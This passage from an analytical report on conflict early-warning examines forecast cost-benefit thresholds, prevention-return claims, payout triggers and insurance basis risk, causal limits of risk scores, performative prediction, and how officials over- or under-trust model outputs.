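| Model's inputs | AUROC, all countries | AUROC, ten years without deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Past violence | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| News topics | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.79 |

Across all countries, adding news coverage to a record of past violence does not improve the forecast. In the hard cases, however, past violence predicts no better than guessing, and all the forecasting skill comes from the news. The margin of error in these cases is wide, from 0.71 to 0.86 for the combined model. A drop in stories about trade and the economy is also informative, because they become less common before an onset.

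Mueller and Rauh assume that an intervention costs $1 billion a month, that a conflict costs $100 billion and that one intervention in four succeeds. The break-even probability is then 1 ÷ (0.25 × 100), or 4%. They also try different cutoffs on the test data and find that the cheapest is 4.7%, close to the break-even. If only one intervention in 20 succeeds, the break-even rises to 20%, and the cheapest cutoff is again close to it.

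At the lower cutoff, precision is 16%. We can roughly estimate recall from the paper's other figures. About 25 interventions a month for 187 months makes nearly 4,700, of which 16%, or about 750, would have come before an onset. If the 2,112 onsets in the data were spread evenly from 1989 to 2020, about 1,040 fell in the test period, so recall was around 70%. It would be lower if onsets became more frequent over those years.

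Both figures mostly reflect countries with recent violence. A country that has been quiet for ten years reaches the cutoff only when its risk is more than 20 times its normal level. Belarus did not reach it before UCDP recorded conflict there in August 2020. Lesotho reached it during its 2014 political crisis, when there was gunfire in what some called a coup attempt, but UCDP recorded no conflict. Tunisia and Cameroon were above the cutoff long before violence began, which suggests that some apparent false alarms are early warnings.

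Mueller and Rauh calculate that interventions at these cutoffs would have saved $13 trillion over the test period, or $1 trillion if only one in 20 succeeded. In the abstract of a later version, they still put the savings from relatively ineffective interventions at over $1 trillion.

The figure of $100 billion per onset is hard to accept, though they call their assumptions relatively conservative. They count an onset whenever a country has any battle death after a month without one, so many of their onsets are fighting that resumes after a short lull. For comparison, they cite a World Bank estimate that Syria's war cost $226 billion in lost output over six years. If the average onset cost $10 billion, the break-even probability would be 40%, and a typical intervention at the lower cutoff would avert $0.4 billion at a cost of $1 billion. But many preventive measures cost far less than $1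 billion a month. The method is useful, but an official should replace both cost figures before relying on the answer.

### Does a dollar of prevention save $103?

Campaigners and officials often quote much more precise returns. *Conflict Response is 100 Times More Costly than Conflict Prevention*, a press release from the advocacy group ONE, puts the saving from every dollar of development spending at up to $103 in future crisis response costs, and attributes its data to research by the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

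*The Urgency of Conflict Prevention* (Mueller, Rauh and colleagues, 2024) estimates that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence, up to $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence, and $27 in countries at war. It is an IMF working paper and represents its authors' views, not the Fund's. An earlier World Bank estimate, based partly on Mueller's work, was $16. The new figures are higher mainly because they count the later rounds of violence that a first conflict makes more likely.

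The calculation uses forecasts from Conflict Forecast. The researchers sort countries into 12 stages of risk and estimate how often countries move from one stage to another. In a simplified version with four stages, a country at very low risk has a 97% chance of staying there for the next quarter. A country in heavy conflict can return to very low risk only by passing through stages where the risk of renewed violence is high. The researchers model a policy as a small shift in these chances towards peace, then compare its cost with all the later losses it prevents, discounted at 4%.

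The size of that shift is an assumption. Mueller and colleagues tested values of 2%, 5% and 10%, and the headline returns use 5%.

| What the headline returns assume | Value |
|---|---|
| Policy succeeds | In 5% of cases |
| Basic cost of the policy | $3 per inhabitant per year |
| Additional cost where violence is worse | $40,000 per expected death |
| Value of a life saved | $900,000 |
| Cost per refugee | $100 |
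| Lost economic output | Up to 9.2% a year in the worst stage |
| Speed of response | Policy starts within a quarter |

These returns estimate what prevention would be worth if it worked 5% of the time, so they cannot be evidence that it works. A policy with no effect would return nothing, however good the forecast. Mueller and colleagues say they are not estimating the true value of specific interventions. They consider the 5% assumption conservative because other research suggests that some interventions can cut violence by close to half. But the study they cite evaluates power-sharing agreements, so it is weak support for the effect of, say, institution-building in a country at peace.

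The results also depend heavily on including lost economic output. Without it, and if policies succeed in only 2% of cases and cost more during wars, prevention pays for itself in just four of the 12 stages.

ONE's version changes the meaning. The $103 is the top of the range and applies to countries with recent violence, and the policy in the model is abstract, not development spending in general. Most importantly, the savings include lives and economic output as well as aid, so they are not "crisis response costs" that a donor would get back. A finance ministry that spent $1 million because of this figure should not expect its own emergency budget to fall by $103 million.

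### Why a range of outcomes is more useful than one number

Suppose a model forecasts an average of 100 deaths next year in each of two countries. In the first, there will almost certainly be between 80 and 120 deaths. In the second, there is a 95% chance of no deaths and a 5% chance of 2,000. A decision-maker who sees only the average can't tell the countries apart, and one who sees only the most likely outcome would think the second is safe. The first country needs steady medical supplies, while the second needs a contingency plan, even though the plan will probably go unused.

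A full distribution also lets different users apply the decision rule to the outcomes that concern them. An embassy might plan around the chance of any deaths, and a refugee agency around the chance of more than 1,000. Neither can work out the probability it needs from an average. Entrants in the VIEWS challenge were asked for distributions partly because PRIO wanted decision-makers to hear about unlikely but alarming risks as well as the most likely outcome.

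### Writing a trigger

A trigger is a decision rule set before the warning arrives. OCHA (2022), the UN's humanitarian coordination office, reported that its trigger pilots covered only climate events and disease outbreaks, and that its leaders were asking whether the approach could work for conflict. Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems* reports that forecasts are no longer the main obstacle to acting early, at least for people displaced by conflict. The persistent problem is linking warnings to actions and money arranged beforehand.

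A usable trigger leaves little room for interpretation. For example, a fund releases $2 million to two named agencies for food and water storage if the forecast published at the start of a month gives a province at least a 30% chance of more than 100 conflict deaths in the next three months. The agreement should also name the dataset and model version, and set how long a province must wait before a second payment. If the supplier retrains the model, a score of 30% may no longer mean the same thing, so the parties need to reset the threshold.

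The fund's managers can choose the threshold by comparing the results different levels would have produced on past forecasts. Suppose the record contains 50 spikes in violence, and each payment costs $2 million and averts $10 million of losses if a spike follows.

| Pay when the risk is at least | Payments | Followed by a spike | Precision | Spikes missed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 40 | 20 | 50% | 30 | $120 million |
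| 10% | 140 | 36 | 26% | 14 | $80 million |

A payment breaks even if it has a 20% chance of coming before a spike. Lowering the threshold adds 100 payments but catches only 16 more spikes, so the added payments have a precision of 16% and lose a net $40 million. Precision across all payments at the lower threshold is still 26%. The fund's managers should therefore look at the precision of the added payments, because the average can hide a loss.

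Triggers for small areas need special care because a forecast can spread the risk too widely. In the Kenya–Somalia example from *The geometry of conflict*, a fund that paid out for every cell where VIEWS forecast more than seven deaths would have made 19 payments, at least 12 of them wrong. A trigger also covers only actions planned beforehand. Wagner and Jaime (2020) warn in *Expanding Forecast Based Action* that early action in conflicts cannot be a solution on its own.

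### Insurance, and who pays when the trigger fails

The UN has begun to insure against other kinds of crisis. OCHA has announced a programme that could release up to $40 million when several disasters threaten at once (allAfrica, *UN Launches Insurance Safety Net to Help Protect Families Before Disasters Strike*, 2026). A separate platform aims to secure more than $3 billion against climate shocks by 2030 (FAO, *UN launches Disaster Risk Financing Platform at COP31*, 2026).

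Insurance for conflict is at an earlier stage. *The Financing for Shock-Driven Food Crisis Facility*, from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), proposes a new fund against food crises that would cover 12 types of risk, including conflict. FAO is seeking an initial $100 million. About half would be held in cash for frequent events, and the rest would buy reinsurance for severe ones. FAO presented an updated blueprint at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 (FAO, 2025).

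VIEWS is developing a conflict index for FAO that is meant for this fund. According to VIEWS, spikes in the index could trigger parametric insurance. This kind of insurance pays an agreed sum when an index reaches a set level, with no assessment of actual losses. PRIO reported that the fund had not launched by February 2026. Simon Polichinel von der Maase of VIEWS presented preliminary research on the triggers at FAO in Rome on 20 April (VIEWS, 2026).

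Parametric insurance can pay quickly, but the payment may not match the loss, a problem insurers call basis risk. This risk is likely to be large here because the index measures conflict, while the harm is hunger. If half of all payments come before a spike in conflict, and 40% of those spikes lead to a food crisis, one payment in five comes before a food crisis caused by conflict.

Under ordinary insurance terms, the cost of a failed trigger would fall on different people depending on the type of failure and the source of the money.

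| Failure | If the money is a cash reserve | If the money is insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Payment without a crisis | The fund has less for the next crisis. | The insurer loses the payment and may raise later premiums. |
| Crisis without a payment | People go without early help, but managers may still be able to use the reserve. | People go without early help, and the fund has already spent the premium. |
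| Crisis much worse than the payment covers | People, aid agencies and donors bear the rest. | The same, because the payment has a fixed limit. |

An insurer therefore has a financial reason to avoid false alarms but not misses. The people at risk have the opposite interest, and they are unlikely to take part when the insurer and the fund negotiate the threshold. Donors who pay the premium would have to insist on a limit on misses as well as false alarms.

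Assa (2026), in *NatPar*, analyses basis risk for natural hazards and proposes that insurers report how often payments would be too high or too low, and by how much. In simulated frost insurance, the fixed limit on payments leaves the insured party with the most extreme losses. But when several regions have extreme losses together, the payments add up and the insurer bears more of the burden. Something similar could happen in a regional wave of conflict like the one in 2011, and an insurer that expected this would charge more.

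Even a fairly good trigger can make insurance expensive. Suppose a policy costs $3 million a year and pays $20 million each time it is triggered. Over 50 years there are five food crises and five payments, but only three of the payments coincide with a crisis. The donors pay $150 million in premiums. The fund receives $100 million, of which $60 million arrives when people need it, so each useful dollar costs the donors $2.50. The policy may still be worth buying if money early in a crisis does much more good than money later. Evaluations of early aid are needed to judge whether it does.

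FAO's design could miss fewer conflicts because it would use real-time data as well as forecasts to trigger payments. If the forecast failed to warn of a conflict, recorded violence could still trigger a payment. But that payment would come after the fighting had begun, and later still where reports of violence are slow to arrive.

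## What a forecast cannot say about causes or the effect of acting

An official who wants to prevent violence needs to know where it is likely and whether a particular action would reduce it. A stability forecast helps only with the first question. To apply the decision rule, the official must also use other evidence to estimate the share of the loss that the action would avert.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

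Some decisions need only a forecast. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) compare a policymaker who sees clouds and is deciding whether to carry an umbrella with one who faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, so a good forecast is enough for the first decision. A rain dance is worth paying for only if it causes rain, which a forecast of rain cannot establish.

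They express this in a formula, where *X* is the action, *Y* is the outcome and *π* is the payoff:

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X}$$

The term before the plus sign is the direct value of the action, which depends on how much it rains, so estimating it requires a prediction. The term after the plus sign is the value of any change the action makes to the rain, so estimating it requires knowledge of causes. For an umbrella, this second term is zero because carrying one does not change the rain.

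A forecast can help decide where to store surgical supplies, because they can be used to treat the wounded if fighting starts and they barely affect whether it does. Sending a mediator is useful only if the mediator can change what the parties do, however high the risk, and a forecast doesn't estimate that effect. Many decisions depend on both the risk and the effect of acting. Troops, for example, might protect civilians during a war and also make the war less likely.

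Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement among older Americans. Patients need months to benefit from the operation, so it is wasted on someone who dies within the year. About 4.2% of patients died between one and 12 months after surgery, but among the 1% whom the model rated most at risk, 43.5% did. (The paper's text gives 56%, but only the 43.5% in its results table fits its statement that this group had a tenth of all the futile operations.) Even here the researchers had to consider causes. They left out deaths in the first month, which the surgery might have caused, and checked whether the riskiest patients also stood to gain most.

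### Why an important input is not a lever

Dashboards often list the inputs that raised a country's score the most. Many of these lists are made with SHAP, the method that produced the odd readings for the United States and Saudi Arabia in the GPI study. SHAP starts from the model's average estimate, adds the inputs in every possible order, and assigns each input the average change it makes. These average changes add up to the difference between the country's score and the model's average estimate. An official can easily mistake the inputs on such a list for things to fix.

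Infant mortality, one of the four inputs to the Goldstone model, may predict war without causing it. Suppose that weak governments cause wars and also fail to prevent infant deaths. Weakness can't be measured directly, so the model uses infant mortality as a stand-in. The model puts one country's risk at 20%, compared with an average of 5%, and SHAP attributes all 15 extra percentage points to infant mortality. Foreign donors then pay for a vaccination campaign that halves infant deaths. The campaign saves children's lives and lowers the model's score, but the government is as weak as before and war is just as likely.

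The list also depends on which inputs the model's makers included. If they add a second measure that nearly duplicates infant mortality, SHAP may split the 15 points between the two, making each look half as important.

An input's absence from the list is equally weak evidence that it has no effect. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, an ordinary regression estimates a weight of 1 ± 0.001 for one input and 4 ± 10 for another. A machine-learning method may predict better by shrinking the uncertain weight, perhaps to zero, even though the input's true effect could be large. They warn that methods tuned for accurate predictions give few useful guarantees about the weights.

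Older statistical studies have encouraged a different mistake. *The perils of policy by p-value* argues that civil-war researchers paid too much attention to statistical significance, which policy advice generally relied on, and too little to whether a variable improved predictions. Checking predictive power is a sensible test of such advice, but a variable such as infant mortality would pass whether or not it causes civil war.

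### When past peacekeeping hides the danger

Training data record what happened after governments and the UN had acted. Suppose 100 ceasefires are fragile and 100 are firm. Without peacekeepers, war would resume after 60% of the fragile ones and 30% of the firm ones. Peacekeepers cut both risks by two-thirds, and the UN sends them mostly to the fragile ceasefires.

| Ceasefires | Risk without peacekeepers | Places with peacekeepers | Wars there | Wars in places without peacekeepers | Rate in the records |
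|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 fragile | 60% | 90 | 18 | 6 | 24% |
| 100 firm | 30% | 10 | 1 | 27 | 28% |

A model trained on these records, with no information about peacekeepers, would learn that fragile ceasefires are slightly safer than firm ones. Its forecasts would be accurate as long as the UN kept sending missions to the same kinds of places. But an official who used the forecasts to decide which missions to close would choose those in the fragile places, where closing them would raise the risk from 20% to 60%.

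Adding peacekeepers to the model's inputs solves the problem only if the data also record how fragile each ceasefire was. Otherwise the model only compares how often war resumes in places with peacekeepers (19%) and without them (33%), and it understates how much peacekeepers reduce the risk. If they cut the risk by only a quarter, war would resume in 43% of places with peacekeepers and 33% of places without them, and peacekeepers would seem to make war more likely.

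Real data show a similar pattern. *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (Fortna 2004) examined 115 periods of peace in or after civil wars since the Second World War. War resumed in 42% of the cases without peacekeepers and 39% of those with them, which suggests that peacekeeping has little effect. The next table separates Fortna's post-Cold War cases into wars that one side won and wars that nobody won.

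| How the war ended | War resumed, no UN peacekeepers | War resumed, UN peacekeepers |
|---|---|---|
| Victory for one side | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| No clear winner | 8 of 16 (50%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| All cases | 11 of 30 (37%) | 9 of 25 (36%) |

Peace is harder to keep after a war that nobody won, and 23 of the 25 UN missions went to such cases. Among these harder cases, war resumed less often where there were peacekeepers. With so few cases, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in three, so the table alone can't show whether peacekeeping helped. After controlling for several other differences between the cases, Fortna concludes that peacekeeping makes an important contribution to lasting peace. Where missions went depended partly on danger, but also on whether states resisted them, as those with large armies, such as India and Nigeria, did in their own civil wars.

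Gilligan and Sergenti (2008), in *Do UN Interventions Cause Peace?*, warn that when cases with and without UN missions differ greatly, a positive result may come from the researchers' choice of statistical model. To address this, they use matching to compare each case that had a mission with similar cases that did not. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, review many later studies and consider the link between peacekeeping and reduced violence strong despite such problems. They want researchers to move on to studying which practices and mandates work.

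Studies that estimate the effect of a policy provide information that a risk score lacks. Hegre, Hultman and Mokleiv Nygård (2019), in *Evaluating the Conflict-Reducing Effect of UN Peacekeeping Operations*, simulated different UN policies for 2001 to 2013. They estimate that spending $200 billion on missions with strong mandates would have reduced major armed conflict by up to two-thirds, compared with no peacekeeping. In a summary of this research, PRIO estimates that if the UN had ended peacekeeping in 2001, three to four more countries would have been in major conflict by 2013. Both figures depend on a statistical estimate of peacekeeping's effect, which is reliable only to the extent that it corrects for where the UN sent peacekeepers.

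Researchers have begun to include prevention in forecasts. Wannefors (2026), in *The Hard Problem of Conflict Forecasting*, trained one model on risk factors and another on risk factors plus signs of restraint, such as agreements and resilient societies. In preliminary results for 2022 to 2026, adding the signs of restraint did not improve the forecasts, although an average of the two models made the fewest wrong predictions of onset. The added signs may not have helped because people sign agreements where the danger is greatest, so an agreement is a sign of both danger and restraint.

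### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can change what happens. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought any authoritative economic forecast would change economic activity and so invalidate itself. Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues introduced the modern framework, also called performative prediction, in a 2020 paper. In this framework, every model, once in use, leads to its own set of outcomes, and a model is fairly judged by its error on those outcomes.

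A forecast can make the event it predicts more likely (self-fulfilling) or less likely (self-defeating). People who work on conflict prevention want their warnings to be self-defeating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the same point about medicine, where doctors predict an illness to prevent it, and notes that acting on predictions can lower a model's measured performance.

Suppose a model correctly gives 100 countries a 20% risk of an onset and issues a warning for each. If nobody acts, about 20 of them will have an onset. If governments act on every warning and halve the risk, about ten will. Precision falls from 20% to 10%, and the model looks badly calibrated, because with a 20% risk, ten or fewer onsets would occur only about six times in a thousand. A model that had put the risk at 10% would get a better Brier score, 0.09 against 0.10, although it would have understated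 the original risk and might have prompted nobody to act.

The number of onsets can't reveal which of these situations an official is in:

| | Forecast | True risk if nobody acts | Effect of the action | Onsets per 100 warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model, useful action | 20% | 20% | Halves the risk | 10 |
| Alarmist model, useless action | 20% | 10% | None | 10 |
| Complacent model, very useful action | 20% | 30% | Cuts the risk by two-thirds | 10 |

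Retraining the model can make things worse. A model retrained on the ten onsets would estimate these countries' risk at 10%. Governments that act only above 15% would then stop helping, and the risk would return to 20%. The warnings would resume after the next retraining.

A published forecast can sometimes stay correct after people react to it. Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved in 1954 that such a forecast exists if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. For example, suppose a higher published risk *p* brings more help, so that the true risk becomes 20% − *p*/2. Publishing 20% lowers the risk to 10%, so the forecast is wrong. The only forecast that comes true is 13.3%, the solution of *p* = 20% − *p*/2.

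*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that forecasters can always find calibrated predictions efficiently, even when people's reactions change abruptly, if the predictions can include some randomness. But it also shows that such predictions may explain none of the variation in outcomes. Calibration is a poor goal in the example above too, because publishing the perfectly calibrated figure of 13.3% leads to about 13 onsets per 100 countries, while publishing the miscalibrated figure of 20% leads to 10.

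A better solution is to label the forecast "20% if nobody acts", which is honest and alarming enough to bring help. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) distinguishes, as this label requires, the risk without the system from the risk observed once people use it. Officials should ask which of these a supplier's score estimates. In a silent trial the two are the same, because nobody acts on the forecasts.

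Suppliers can abuse this argument by claiming that every false alarm was a war prevented. Such a claim is worth considering only if the supplier can say who acted on the warning, when and how.

### Warnings that do harm

A warning might also make violence more likely. Investors who read that a country is at risk might leave, and the loss of jobs and tax revenue could weaken its government. Militias might arm because they expect their rivals to. According to Schvitz and colleagues, a presentation at the EU workshop noted that instability itself can deter investment, but there appears to be no documented case of a published conflict forecast causing capital flight or a war.

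The closest documented cases of forecasts affecting what they predict come from markets. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites research showing that mathematical models of stock prices influence traders, and that price estimates from the property website Zillow affect what houses sell for. A conflict score probably has a smaller effect, because traders and house buyers use those numbers to set a price, while an investor might consider the score alongside credit ratings, news and embassy advice.

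A small effect would also be very hard to detect. If publishing a warning raised the risk from 20% to 25%, researchers would need about 1,100 published warnings and as many comparable unpublished ones to have a good chance of detecting the increase.

Repression is a more serious worry. A government that receives a forecast of unrest in a province could send negotiators, or it could arrest the organisers and cut off the internet. There appears to be no documented case of a government using a conflict forecast against its opponents, but this is only weak reassurance because a government that did so would have good reason to hide it.

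For *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 forecasting experts about the harms of forecasting. One had seen people so fascinated by producing forecasts that they didn't think about how others would use them. At a related panel, specialists in migration and refugee crises described how forecasting errors can hurt vulnerable people and misdirect resources. An accurate forecast could also cause harm if it were used for repression.

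The researchers suggest asking what would happen if a forecast were published and if it were not. CAST's province-level forecasts are already open to anyone with an account, and most governments have their own police and intelligence reports, so withholding a national risk score would protect few people. There is a stronger case for restricting access to a detailed local forecast that draws on confidential reports from activists or aid workers. Panellists at the EU workshop also wanted some forecasts to stay confidential.

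Counting only deaths can make repression look like prevention. Wannefors includes "quelled dissent" among the things that can limit violence before a conflict breaks out. That description may be accurate, but an agency that judges success by deaths alone would give a crackdown the same credit as a negotiated settlement.

### Evidence that would fill the gap

The most basic missing information is a record of what people did after each warning. An organisation could note who received the warning, what they did, where, when and at what cost, and record any decision to do nothing. Participants in the EU workshop called for structured databases of past interventions, and thought that software could extract much of the information from existing text. The Building Peaceful Societies Evidence Gap Map, a catalogue of evaluations from the research organisation 3ie, already provides some of the groundwork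 by listing studies such as Gilligan and Sergenti's by method, country and outcome.

Studies of prevented atrocities could also help. The June 2026 conference agenda from Uppsala University describes success stories in this field as often anecdotal, with a few cases coming up repeatedly. Its panel on atrocity prevention was to discuss using early-warning datasets to choose cases more systematically. This would be an improvement, but a high-risk country may stay peaceful without help. Of 100 countries with a 20% risk, 80 would stay peaceful without help. If help halved the risk, 90 would. Only ten of those 90, or one in nine, would have stayed peaceful because of the help, and it would be hard to identify those ten through case studies.

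Comparing places that received help with similar places that did not is a more reliable way to estimate the effect of helping. If a fund can afford to help only half of the provinces above its risk threshold, it can choose them by lottery. If it can help all of them eventually, it can randomise the order and compare early recipients with those still waiting. The threshold also allows a useful comparison without a lottery. If payments start at a forecast risk of 30%, provinces at 29% and 31% are nearly alike, but only those at 31% get money.

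A randomised trial would need about 200 cases with help and 200 without to have a good chance of detecting that help halves the risk from 20% to 10%. At 15 country warnings a year, collecting those cases would take more than 25 years, so such trials are practical only for smaller areas or more frequent events. A trial would need even more cases if neighbouring provinces were part of the same war. Nobody can randomise peacekeeping missions, because they need political agreement, but researchers might be able to randomise local mediation and cash payments.

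Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about another policy decision in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They find that an algorithm could help judges decide whom to jail before trial, but stress that getting this benefit requires unbiased estimates of what would have happened under different decisions.

### Is it enough to know where to send help?

Forecasters can reply that officials already send help without knowing much about its effects, so they may as well send it to the right places. According to the VoxEU article, countries tend to get attention only once violence has started, partly because earlier efforts may prove unnecessary. A better forecast could correct this without anyone measuring what mediation achieves.

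A forecast can help planners decide where to prepare for fighting even if it doesn't identify the cause, because food, medical supplies and evacuation plans are useful whatever caused the fighting. Planners should still consider the side effects of these preparations, since fighters may seize stored food.

Ranking countries by risk shows where prevention would help most only if the action works and reduces the risk by about the same proportion everywhere. Suppose mediation would cut one country's risk of war by a twentieth, from 40% to 38%, and another's by two-fifths, from 15% to 9%. A policymaker who went by risk alone would send the mediator to the first country, even though mediation would reduce the risk by two percentage points there and six in the second.

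Such cases may be common. Data for Peace's *Agenda, Tuesday 16 June (Stockholm)* (2026) includes a session by the UN human rights office, which maintains that earlier engagement is more effective because politics is still more open. If that is right, prevention has the least chance of working in some of the countries at the top of a risk list.

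## How people misjudge a model's output: too much trust and too little

A well-tested forecast is useful only if officials give it the right amount of weight. Some will trust it too much and accept it even when other evidence should make them doubt it, which is called automation bias. Others will trust it too little and prefer human judgement even though the model has the better record. This is called algorithm aversion, and it often follows seeing the model make a mistake.

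Both errors have led to deaths in military operations. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe two accidents in 2003 in which too much trust in the Patriot missile system contributed to three deaths. The system's automatic identification failed, and established practice favoured leaving it on its automatic settings. The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes trusted their system too little in 1988, when they shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

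The signs would be harder to spot in an office that uses risk scores. An officer with automation bias might drop a country from a watch list because its score is low, despite embassy reports that its soldiers have not been paid. An officer with algorithm aversion might stop reading the monthly forecast after two warnings that were not followed by instability.

### How one model can encourage both errors

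The imaginary model issues warnings for 15 of 100 peaceful countries. Anyone following it would see four out of five of those warnings prove false and 98% of its low scores prove right.

Experiments on other tasks suggest that officials may trust a model less after seeing it make mistakes. In five studies by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing than others to tie their own rewards to it, even if they had seen it outperform a human. Officials who follow conflict warnings will see many apparent mistakes, even when the probabilities are right. If three independent warnings each correctly give a 20% chance of violence, there is a 51% chance that no violence follows any of them.

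People may also trust a model's low scores too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. These errors include omissions, where someone fails to act because the aid gave no alert. In conflict forecasting, an omission would mean ignoring trouble in a country the model rates as safe, as the Goldstone model rated Egypt before 2011. Officials might therefore do too little, either because they distrust a model's warnings or because they trust its low scores too much.

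### What the aircraft experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with a limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

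People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20% chance of changing an answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25% for people with a moderate amount and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge rely on it too much, and the most knowledgeable rely on it about the right amount.

The rates don't establish that. If a 20% rate indicates wariness, a 16% rate should indicate even more. Changing an answer also wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. Participants had identified only 53% of the aircraft correctly during practice, barely better than chance, so they had little reason to stick with their first answers.

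Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they analysed good and bad advice separately, using only the easier rounds, where a careful participant could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8% chance of following its advice, compared with 18% for the other group, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

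The cadets' military training may explain the gap, but so may other differences between the groups. The cadets answered in 2025, three years after the public, and came from one American institution instead of nine countries. They were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%.

Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as "extensively tested" and 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The public's rates were almost the same under both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a strength, but the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the description did not indicate how accurate it was. The cadets were responding to a claim of testing, much like an official who reads "validated" in a supplier's brochure.

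The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates their aversion to AI advice, because it seems to include people who already had the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed. The public sample had 1,592 easy rounds with AI advice, and the advice should have been right in about 800 of them. The study counts 718 rejections of correct advice, far more than the number of people likely to have disagreed with it.

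### How far an aircraft resembles a country

In both tasks, someone forms a view, sees advice from a system they can't inspect, and decides whether to change their mind. The tasks otherwise differ a good deal.

| | Aircraft task | Country forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Friend or enemy | A probability, such as 20% |
| Time to decide | Seconds | Days or weeks |
| Other information | A guide to wing and tail shapes | Embassy reports, intelligence, colleagues' views |
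| Checking the advice | Compare the picture with the guide | Wait months for an outcome that can't prove a 20% forecast wrong |
| Cost of an error to the reader | None | Money, reputation, relations with the country |

An official has more time and knowledge to catch a bad forecast than the participants in the aircraft experiments had, but much less chance to learn from experience how far to trust the model. The experiments show that people sometimes follow wrong advice they could have checked, but we can't use them to estimate how often a foreign ministry would follow a wrong score.

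No published experiment appears to have had officials read a conflict model's scores and then make decisions. *Perceived risk of military conflict and policy preferences* is a related survey experiment that shows members of the German public how likely military experts think a war with Russia is and asks them about defence policy. It does not test how officials respond, or how anyone responds to a model's scores.

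*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* reports the closest test of how people use machine forecasts, an eight-month competition with 1,085 users and 398 real forecasting problems. Skilled forecasters who could see machine forecasts did better than those who saw only historical data. This suggests that people can use such forecasts well when they are good at forecasting and know their forecasts will be scored, but few country desks meet either condition.

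Experience in a subject may not be enough to make someone a good judge of a model's output. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that lay people often preferred an algorithm's advice to a person's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less, and their accuracy suffered. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) reports that people divide about equally when they have a simple choice between a human and an algorithm, so an organisation can't assume that its staff will favour one over the other.

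### What a number does to a decision

Some officials worry that a precise probability will look more scientific than it is and encourage reckless action. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser tested this in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017) with 407 national security officials in two American military education programmes. The officials read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others that there was a 65% chance they were there. They rated their support for acting, and for waiting for more information, on seven-point scales.

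Giving the officials numbers instead of words did not make them more reckless. Among the 199 who considered only the rescue, average support for acting fell from 5.3 with words to 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting rose from 3.1 to 4.1. Among the other 208, who considered three kinds of operation, the overall drop in support was tiny and could easily have been chance.

Friedman and colleagues do not know why numbers made some people more cautious, but simple arithmetic may be part of the reason. The rescue was "very likely" to succeed (80% in the numerical version) if the hostages were there, which was "likely" (65%). The two phrases sound encouraging together, but multiplying the numbers gives only a 52% chance of success.

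In a second experiment, the 208 officials made their own estimates of the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Those who used percentages chose more extreme values than those who used a seven-word scale, and their Brier scores were 14% worse. The difference in scores was not statistically significant among the better half of the group. An organisation that asks desk officers for their own probabilities, as in a silent trial, should therefore train them first.

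People also interpret words for probability differently. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman (2018) describes the regret of General Gray, who worked on the American plan for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Sixteen years later, Gray still wished he had insisted on figures, because others had misread the word "fair" in the military's assessment. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) found that people understood verbal scales better when the scales were based on evidence of what the words mean to readers. These scales outperformed the ones used by American and British intelligence.

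A clear number doesn't help someone who applies the wrong threshold. Bressan reports that some analysts consider "more likely than not" the only threshold that matters. Forecasts of onset almost never reach 50%, so these analysts would ignore nearly every warning, including the 20% warnings that justified mediation in the earlier example.

### Why American analysts ignored a crowd

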